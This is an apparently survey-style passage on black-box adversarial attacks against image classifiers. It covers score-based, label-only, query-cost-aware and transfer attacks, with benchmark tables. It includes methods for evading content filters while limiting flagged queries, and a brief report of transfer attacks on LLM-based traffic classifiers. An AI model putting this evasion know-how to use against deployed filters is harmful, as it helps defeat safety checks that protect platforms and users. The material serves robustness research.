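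Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a version of their attack with independent signs approaches a point where the gradient is zero, if the loss is smooth and the perturbation's size is unlimited. The proof does not cover the faster version, which uses one sign per channel.

Because Square Attack makes large jumps, it can also succeed where gradient masking leaves local slopes uninformative. In the original tests, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 59.8% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, but only 16.7% against Square Attack. It kept 80.1% against the bandit attack and 87.6% against SimBA, so avoiding gradient calculations was not enough by itself to overcome the masking. Square Attack's resistance to masking is one reason AutoAttack includes it.

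In the ℓ2 version, all the pixels share one perturbation budget. The attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

### Random search over a few pixels

Sparse-RS applies the same kind of search to an ℓ0 budget. It keeps a set of k changed pixels. Each round, it swaps some of them for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and accepts the swap if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels over time, much as Square Attack shrinks its squares.

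BruSLeAttack simplifies the choice of colours by creating one synthetic image at the start and taking each pixel of the adversarial example from either that image or the original. This leaves only the choice of which pixels to replace. The attack records how earlier replacements affected the loss and uses a Bayesian model of these results to choose the next pixels.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested BruSLeAttack on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.1% of images by changing 10 pixels, after an average of 98 queries. With 30 pixels, it fooled the network on every image after an average of 22 queries. On ImageNet, it fooled a ResNet-50 on every image, after an average of 425 queries with 100 pixels and 160 with 300. The one-pixel attack had needed at least 12,400 queries on CIFAR-10. Changing a few more pixels makes the search far easier because many different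 combinations then work.

### STROKE

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) perturbs an image with short coloured lines instead of scattered pixels. Each line is a filled, rotated rectangle defined by its position, angle, length, width and colour. In the main untargeted tests, every line is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

The attack first adds strokes one at a time, each time trying 25 random strokes and keeping the one that leaves the original class least probable. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack starts refining them. It removes one stroke, tries 25 replacements and keeps a replacement only if it improves on the old stroke. In a test on ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels, refinement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% coverage setting, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

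Gupta and colleagues compared STROKE with three other score-based attacks. Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, searches for a single connected patch, and IMPACT uses an evolutionary search to build several irregular patches. TPA, an older patch attack, never succeeded on more than 60% of the images in the untargeted tests, so the table below omits it. The table gives success rates on ImageNet at the 2% setting with a limit of 10,000 queries. The untargeted columns also give the average number of queries, counting each failed attack as 10,000. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

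| Network | STROKE, untargeted | IMPACT, untargeted | Patch-RS, untargeted | STROKE, targeted | IMPACT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4%, 796 | 96.4%, 1,044 | 93.6%, 1,408 | 43.0% | 57.8% |
| VGG-16 | 100%, 176 | 95.2%, 1,069 | 94.4%, 1,191 | 80.0% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2%, 1,131 | 95.0%, 1,157 | 91.8%, 1,524 | 70.8% | 48.2% |

The figures for the three rival attacks come from the IMPACT paper. When Gupta and colleagues reran the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 under matched conditions, IMPACT reached 95.8% with 839 queries, close to STROKE's results. The main difference was computing time, which was 0.22 seconds per image for STROKE, 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT.

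STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage of the whole batch reaches 2%, so individual images can exceed that figure. Images it has already fooled still count towards the average. If 90% of a batch were fooled at 0.5% coverage, the remaining images could reach 15.5% before the average reached 2%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stopped them first. Patch-RS and IMPACT work within fixed areas, so part of STROKE's advantage may come from larger changes to the hardest images.

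Gupta and colleagues also photographed the altered images with a phone. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%, which made IMPACT the more successful attack on the photographs.

### Results on undefended networks

The next table covers untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 with at most 10,000 queries. The older results come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the 2026 results come from Dashtbani and colleagues. Both count queries only for successful attacks. SignHunter tries to find the signs of the gradient by flipping blocks of the perturbation between +ε and −ε, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones.

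| Attack | Success, 2019 paper | Average queries | Median queries | Success, 2026 | Average queries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | – | – | – | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Bandits | 98.6% | 727 | 136 | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | 99.9% | 129 | 39 | 100% | 314 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 73 | 11 | 100% | 74 |

Square Attack's average was almost the same in both studies, while SignHunter's more than doubled and the bandit attack's fell by 41%. Different code and settings probably explain much of these differences, so the exact ratios between attacks are uncertain. The medians are much lower than the averages because a few difficult images take thousands of queries. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was 1, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

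The ranking was similar on CIFAR-10. Dashtbani and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries against ResNet-18, compared with 213 for both the bandit attack and SignHunter, and 347 for NES.

The attacks' success rates differ more when the query limit is lower. With at most 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.5% for Square Attack and 87.1% for the bandit attack. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the rates were 97.9% and 76.5%, so Square Attack keeps its advantage there even though the argument about filters applies to convolutional networks.

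The search is slower under an ℓ2 budget. In the original tests on ResNet-50 with a budget of 5, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images and Square Attack on 0.7%. SimBA-DCT averaged 582 queries and Square Attack 616, but Square Attack's average included hard images that SimBA-DCT never solved. On the images that both attacks and the bandit attack solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 563 queries with a median of 446, while Square Attack averaged 287 with a median of 116.

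Results can differ for targeted attacks. Panebianco and colleagues tried to make a network label 150 pictures of cats as dogs. Square Attack needed fewer queries than SimBA but failed on 13 images. The researchers allowed Square Attack 10,000 iterations and SimBA 100,000, so the failures don't show that SimBA is more reliable with the same number of queries.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

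The ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 in these comparisons equals 12.75/255, more than three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, used 4/255 and attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training. Square Attack was the strongest of their black-box attacks on these networks, but its success rates were low:

| Adversarially trained network | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
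|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.6% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 8.7% | 26.0% |

The reported figure for an undefended ResNet-50 is 79.0%, although 79% is also reported as Square Attack's rate at 16/255. On the adversarially trained networks, Square Attack fooled the classifier on only a third to two fifths as many images as AutoAttack, which has white-box access. Many images on which a query attack fails therefore still have adversarial examples within the same budget.

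With enough queries, a score-based attack can nearly match the best white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries each time, on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. This left 88.25% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack of the time. But it took up to a million queries per image, and the images had only 784 pixels.

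Adversarial training against faint changes did not protect against STROKE. At the 2% setting, STROKE fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on every image, needing an average of 243 queries for the one trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 381 for the one trained for an ℓ2 budget of 3. Strokes can change a pixel's colour completely, which is far more than either network was trained to resist. Gupta and colleagues also combined BagNet17, another network, with PatchGuard, a defence designed for localized changes. This limited STROKE's success rate to 55.2% and raised the average to 4,817 queries.

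## Query attacks that see only the label

With label-only access, an attacker who changes an image slightly usually learns nothing, because the same label comes back. Square Attack would not work here because it relies on small changes in the scores. The label is informative only near a decision boundary, where a small change can flip it. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with emails.

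The attacker finds the boundary by bisection. Given the original image and a misclassified one, such as random noise, the attacker sends the classifier the image halfway between them. If the original label comes back, the boundary lies in the half nearer the misclassified image, and otherwise it lies in the half nearer the original. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of 1,024. This gives a misclassified image right next to the boundary, but it usually still looks nothing like the original. The rest of the attack searches for a point on the boundary closer to the original.

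### Boundary Attack's random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind to work well on ImageNet networks. It starts from random pixels, or from a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted, and repeats three steps:

1. Move the image a short way in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same.
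2. Send the result, and discard the move if the image is no longer misclassified.
3. Otherwise, take a small step towards the original, and keep it if the image is still misclassified.

If the boundary is almost flat over the length of a random move, about half of the moves should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the moves. It adjusts the steps towards the original image in a similar way, and stops when those steps are close to zero.

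On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini-Wagner. Boundary Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does little to stop it. On networks protected by defensive distillation, FGSM failed completely, while the typical length of Boundary Attack's perturbations grew by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

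### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it discards, although each one shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both the successes and the failures to estimate which way the boundary faces. The ℓ2 version of their attack repeats four steps:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to get a misclassified point x next to the boundary.
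2. Send B probes, each a tiny random change to x, and estimate from their labels the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified.
4. Bisect between the new image and the original, which usually gives a boundary point closer to the original than x was.

The estimator in the second step is

ĝ = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ

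where each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1. The value φᵢ is +1 if the classifier gets x + δuᵢ wrong and −1 if it returns the original label, and φ̄ is the average of these values. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when x lies slightly to one side of the boundary, so that one label comes back more often than the other.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the misclassified region lies to the right. Probes in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) land in that region and count as +1, while probes in the directions (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) miss it and count as −1. Reversing the two failed directions and adding all four gives (2.8, 0), which points directly right because the vertical components cancel.

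For a flat boundary and an image with d values, where d is much larger than B, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about √(2B/πd). With B = 100 probes and d = 150,528, the cosine is 0.02, the same as for NES with 60 directions. At the boundary, a label is therefore nearly two thirds as useful as a score for estimating a direction. The attacker also needs queries to reach the boundary and to return to it after each step.

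The first iteration uses 100 probes, and the count grows in proportion to the square root of the iteration number, so the hundredth iteration uses 1,000. Under the paper's precision rule, each ℓ2 bisection takes about 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image. For ℓ∞ attacks, the step uses only the signs of ĝ.

### Searching over directions

Ray-search attacks search over directions from the original image. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) defines g(θ) as the distance from the original to the boundary in direction θ. Although the label changes abruptly, g usually changes smoothly with θ, so the paper's attack, OPT, can estimate the gradient of g from random changes of direction, much as a score-based attack estimates the gradient of the loss. OPT then uses this estimate to turn θ towards a nearer part of the boundary. But each measurement of g requires a full bisection.

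*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces most of these bisections with single queries. If the boundary is 5 units away along θ, the attacker sends the image 5 units away along a slightly different direction. If the classifier mislabels it, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Each query gives only the sign of the change in g, but averaging many random directions, each multiplied by its sign, produces a usable gradient estimate, as in HopSkipJump. With 200 directions and ten queries per bisection, OPT would need 2,000 queries for one estimate and Sign-OPT about 200.

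Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and OPT on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the median ℓ2 size of each attack's perturbations against a ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 40.9 |
| OPT | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |

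Targeted attacks are much harder, partly because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class and can get stuck at a distant part of the boundary.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches along rays for ℓ∞ adversarial examples without estimating a gradient. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear score moves every value by the same amount, so RayS considers only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs in one block of the image at a time. After each flip, it makes one query at the shortest adversarial distance found so far. If the label there is correct, RayS undoes the flip. Otherwise, it bisects to find the new, shorter distance. After trying every block, it repeats the process with twice as many blocks.

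On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images, Sign-OPT on 36.0%, HopSkipJump on 19.9% and OPT on 14.2%. The HopSkipJump figure looks too low. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was already 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it would have succeeded on more than half of the images at ε = 0.05. In later tests, reported in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), RayS still needed far fewer queries than HopSkipJump to reach a median perturbation of 8/255 (328 against 3,591). With enough queries, HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations, because RayS never accepts a flip that temporarily makes the perturbation larger.

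More recent attacks refine RayS. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the bisections by comparing two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one of them gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find the exact distance to the boundary along either one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, proved that RayS approximates the signs of the gradient, and therefore the FGSM direction, as long as each round picks blocks close to the most influential ones. Their attack, DPAttack, finds a better starting direction without using any queries. It generates noise that is stronger at the spatial frequencies that vary most within the original image, then takes the sign of each value. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.315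 for uniform noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then flips groups of neighbouring pixels that already share a sign, because a fixed block can contain pixels that need opposite changes.

### How many more queries labels require

RayS averaged 574 queries on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with a median of 296. In 2026 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, with the same type of network, perturbation budget and query limit, Square Attack averaged 74 queries and NES 1,406. All three attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images. RayS, which sees only labels, therefore needed about eight times as many queries as Square Attack, the best score-based attack, but less than half as many as NES. This comparison is rough because the results come from different papers, and the RayS figures date from 2020. Refinements such as ADBA have probably narrowed the gap.

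With many more queries, the difference in strength can disappear or reverse. Chen and Gu gave each query attack up to 40,000 queries on CIFAR-10 networks trained with five defences. The table shows the robust accuracy at ε = 0.031.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
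| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the last three networks, RayS found adversarial examples that a white-box attack had missed. Chen and Gu's explanation is that the other attacks optimize losses that can poorly indicate how close an image is to being misclassified. RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly.

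### Sparse attacks with labels only

An ℓ0 attack can start from a misclassified image that differs from the original almost everywhere and gradually restore the original pixel values. After each restoration, the attacker queries the model to check whether the image is still misclassified. The Pointwise attack does this greedily. SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search over masks that mark which pixels stay changed.

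Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, use reinforcement learning to plan the restorations. A small neural network chooses among seven actions, each of which combines a group size with one of three rules for the order of restoration:

- **Primary** restores the values with the smallest changes first.
- **Safe** forms random groups and starts with those that have the largest average change.
- **Memory** starts with groups whose values it has most often restored successfully on this image.

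Each group contains about 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the values that are still changed, with a minimum of one. Each action tries restoring up to 32 groups, using one query per group, and undoes any restoration that makes the attack fail. RLGPA then forms new groups from the remaining changes. The planner receives information about the attack's progress, including the queries left and the recent success of each action, but not the image itself. It keeps learning from one image to the next.

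The tests covered 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. The table shows the median share of input values that still differed from the original image, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Setting | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 42.24% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
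| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 74.64% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

RLGPA was the best of the three in every row except the targeted CIFAR-10 attack with 1,000 queries, where SparseEvo did much better. In the untargeted attacks, RLGPA changed about 8 values on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet. σ-zero, which has white-box access, needed to change only about 4 and 15.

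The learned planner does about as well as a good fixed rule. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test with 2,000 queries, the full attack changed a median of 24.5 values, while always using the Memory rule with medium-sized groups changed 25.5, which was not a significant difference. When the attack kept its original groups instead of forming new ones, the median rose to 128. Training did improve the planner. After training on 40 images, its median on 20 other images fell from 165 to 23.

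Zhou and colleagues left score-based attacks out of their query comparison because one set of scores gives an attacker much more information than one label. A query count therefore measures how often an attacker has to contact the system, but not how much the attacker learns from each reply.

### When some queries cost more than others

Counting all queries equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. But a social media site that filters banned images may suspend an account after several violations, while thousands of harmless uploads have no consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate the queries that the classifier flags as bad from the rest, and define the attacker's cost as

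cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total includes the flagged queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the penalty for a flagged one. They measured both counts on a ResNet-50, treating the original label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
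|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 |

The filter flags at least half of the queries in every case. About half of the queries in a bisection land on the flagged side of the boundary, and so do about half of HopSkipJump's probes.

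An attacker can avoid most of the flags by replacing bisection with a line search, which starts on the misclassified side and moves towards the original in small steps until the filter flags an image. To locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval, bisection takes 10 queries, about 5 of which are flagged. A line search can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Searching first in large steps and then in small ones takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

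This changes the ranking of the ℓ2 attacks. OPT uses the most queries of the four because it measures so many distances, but with a line search each measurement needs only one flagged query. OPT then needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than the original HopSkipJump. A version of HopSkipJump that uses OPT's gradient estimator needed the fewest, about 610.

But these savings require many harmless queries, more than a million per image for the modified HopSkipJump. By the paper's figures, the modified attack is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and X that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear which version would be cheaper in practice. The case for modifying RayS is much stronger. Line searches cut its flagged queries from 244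 to about 103 and raised its harmless ones only from 84 to about 290. A two-stage search that stops early reduced both counts.

Score-based attacks usually start from the original image, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. An attack that succeeds quickly could still trigger fewer flags in total, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would reveal its scores.

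Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that counting only flagged queries ignores the resources the others require. In their example, an attacker on X needs 10 new accounts to replace those suspended over 100 flagged posts, but about 400 accounts to send a million harmless posts without exceeding the daily limit. If a flagged query is weighted c times as heavily as a harmless one, their search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the misclassified end of the interval. This is ordinary bisection when c = 1, and it approaches a line search as c grows.

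They also reduced the number of flags from HopSkipJump's probes, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought hard to do. They move the centre of the probes further into the misclassified region, so that fewer probes cross the boundary, and give more weight to those that do. When each flagged query counted as much as 1,000 unflagged ones, the two changes cut HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation by about half for the same weighted total of queries, on both networks in their main comparison. Their version also beat the line-search version of HopSkipJump when they counted only flagged queries.

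## Attacks carried over from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the adversarial example on a surrogate model, such as a public network for the same task or one trained on similar data. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the target only the finished image. Limiting queries does not prevent this, because one submission is enough. But the attacker gets no feedback from the target while making the image and cannot know in advance whether it will work.

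If an attacker moves an image a small distance ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about ε times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For example, if the substitute's gradient is (2, 1) and the target's is (1, 2), the cosine is 0.8, so the attack raises the target's loss about 80% as much as a white-box attack of the same size. If the target's gradient is (−1, 2) instead, the cosine is 0 and the attack has almost no effect on the loss.

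Ambra Demontis and colleagues explained in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) that attacks transfer better if the target has large gradients, the surrogate's gradients point the same way as the target's, and the surrogate's loss varies smoothly. If the loss is irregular, the attack can end at a maximum that exists only in the surrogate, so simple surrogates can be better than complex ones.

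Adversarial examples can carry over even when the substitute and the target are very different kinds of model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports attacks on language models that classify network traffic. On average across eight combinations of model and dataset, examples made for a logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, and those made for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, succeeded 50.1% of the time.

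### Why plain iteration overfits

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, an undefended ResNet-50 as the substitute model.

FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and Inception-v3, another convolutional network, on 32.8%. I-FGSM, which takes ten steps, each a tenth of the size, fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but Inception-v3 on only 17.7% and the transformer ViT on 7.5%. The extra steps made the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate by following details of its loss that the other networks don't share. This resembles overfitting to training data, and many of the remedies are similar.

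The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) averages out some of these details by remembering earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Here g starts at zero, α is the step size, Π is the projection onto the budget, and μ sets how much of the previous g to keep. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives every step a comparable influence on g. With μ = 0, the method is I-FGSM.

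Suppose μ = 1 and the first two gradients for a pair of pixels are (2, 2) and (3, −1). After normalisation they become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, −0.25), which add up to (1.25, 0.25). At the second step, I-FGSM would start lowering the second pixel, while MI-FGSM keeps raising it. With momentum, a new gradient direction has to persist over several steps before it changes the course of the attack. Momentum raised the success rate to 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.5% on ViT.

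### Making the attack less specific to the surrogate

Later gradient methods also average gradients over points near the current image. GRA (Gradient Relevance Attack) does this and takes smaller steps on pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. MEF (Maximin Expected Flatness) looks for a region where even the lowest loss nearby is high. If the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an image from such a region will probably still have a high loss on the target, while an image at a narrow peak may not.

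Input-transformation attacks alter the image before computing each gradient. DIM (Diverse Inputs Method) randomly resizes and pads it, so the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. Other attacks shift the image, mix in other images, or shuffle and rotate its blocks. OPS, the strongest in the benchmark, combines many such operations with random perturbations and averages the gradients.

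A feature loss targets the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final scores, which depend more on the particular network. Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) computes gradients for many randomly masked copies of the image to find which internal features consistently support the true label, then suppresses those features. Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) refines FIA's feature weights to rely less on features specific to the surrogate.

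Some attacks change only the surrogate's backward pass. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, and they also block the gradient there. BPA (Backward Propagation Attack) replaces their slope with that of a smooth function, which lets the gradient through without changing the network's predictions. DRA (Distribution Relevant Attack) instead fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely.

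The attacker can train a second network, called a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in one pass, so most of the computation happens during training. Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) trains the generator to make the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image differ as much as possible from those for the original.

The table gives success rates from the benchmark. The last column is for an adversarially trained network.

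| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | repeated steps | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA | nearby gradients | 97.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| MEF | flat maximum | 99.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| DIM | resizing and padding | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
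| OPS | many transformations | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| BFA | feature loss | 98.4% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| BPA | changed backward pass | 96.2% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 43.9% |
| DRA | fine-tuned surrogate | 94.3% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| LTP | trained generator | 99.6% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% |

Ensemble attacks target several surrogates at once by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. A basic attack on an ensemble of four convolutional networks, including the ResNet-50, fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin, another transformer, on 65.3%. MI-FGSM with the ResNet-50 alone fooled them on 14.5% and 28.1%.

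The benchmark doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation. Many recent methods compute gradients for several copies of the image at each step, so ten steps can take far more computation than ten steps of MI-FGSM. Newer attacks aren't always better. AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, averaged 39.9% over all the networks, while VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averaged 52.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame such results on papers that compare new attacks with weak baselines.

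### What the high success rates count

Wang, Ge and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including images the target would have got wrong anyway. This matters most for the adversarially trained network. They don't report its accuracy on unmodified images, but even very weak attacks have success rates of about 40%, and the lowest rate for any untargeted attack is 38.4%, so the network probably misclassified most of these images before the attack. If it normally gets 38% wrong, I-FGSM adds less than 2 percentage points and OPS about 23. The problem is much smaller for ViT, where I-FGSM's total success rate is only 7.5%.

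The budget of 16/255 is also four times the usual ImageNet budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on 500 images that every network had classified correctly. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, OPS fooled three newer networks on an average of 71.9% of images at 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255. The average for PGD fell from 6.2% to 2.8%. Both attacks still fooled the surrogate on more than 96% of images at 4/255, so the drop is in transfer to the newer networks.

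Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that large perturbations can succeed by spoiling the image for any classifier, without exploiting a weakness the networks share. This probably explains part of the fall from 71.9% to 14.3%, but a smaller perturbation budget also makes a real shared weakness harder to exploit. The two figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

### Getting a chosen label

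Making another network return one particular wrong label is much harder than making it return any wrong label. A targeted attack has to push the image into the same class's region in both networks, while an untargeted attack works even if the two networks give the altered image different wrong labels.

The benchmark allowed 300 steps for these attacks. The table shows how often each one produced the chosen label, again mostly with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

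| Attack | Main idea | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | feature loss designed for untargeted attacks | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Logit | raises the chosen class's logit directly | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| Everywhere | attacks many regions of the image | 44.5% | 23.0% |
| CFM | mixes in features of other images | 46.9% | 21.6% |
| M3D | trained generator | 59.0% | 32.5% |
| L2T | learned transformations | 79.4% | 41.5% |

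BFA had an untargeted success rate of 84.8% on Inception-v3. The Logit attack avoids cross-entropy loss, whose gradient fades once the surrogate is confident in the attacker's chosen label. CFM (Clean Feature Mixup) randomly mixes features from unmodified images into the surrogate's layers. The perturbation has to work despite these added features, which makes it less dependent on the surrogate's exact internal values.

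In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, L2T beat Everywhere on every undefended network, even though L2T was designed for untargeted attacks. These results don't fully support the researchers' claims that Everywhere is the best input-transformation attack for this task and that methods designed for chosen labels generally do better.

A basic ensemble is not enough for targeted attacks. It produced the chosen label almost every time on three of its four surrogates, but never on ViT. Against the adversarially trained network, every attack except OPS succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% on the undefended ViT. This result differs so much from the others that it needs replication. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, all on undefended networks, OPS produced the chosen label on an average of 11.7% of images at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255.

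### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a classifier err on most of the images it is added to. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find a small extra change that does, adds it to δ and projects the sum back within the norm bound. It repeats this pass until δ fools the classifier on a large enough share of the images.

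A universal perturbation can't be stronger than the best perturbation for each image within the same budget, but the attacker can prepare it before seeing the image, which is useful for live video. It can also transfer between models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) describes earlier work by Neekhara and colleagues in which one perturbation worked across frames and videos, and against detectors it had not been made for.

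### Choosing a surrogate

Transfer is not symmetric. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that examples made for VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, while examples made for Inception-v2 rarely fooled VGG networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates for every attack tested. According to the gradient estimate, this asymmetry can arise because one network may have larger gradients or a less regular loss, even though the angle between the two networks' gradients is the same in both directions.

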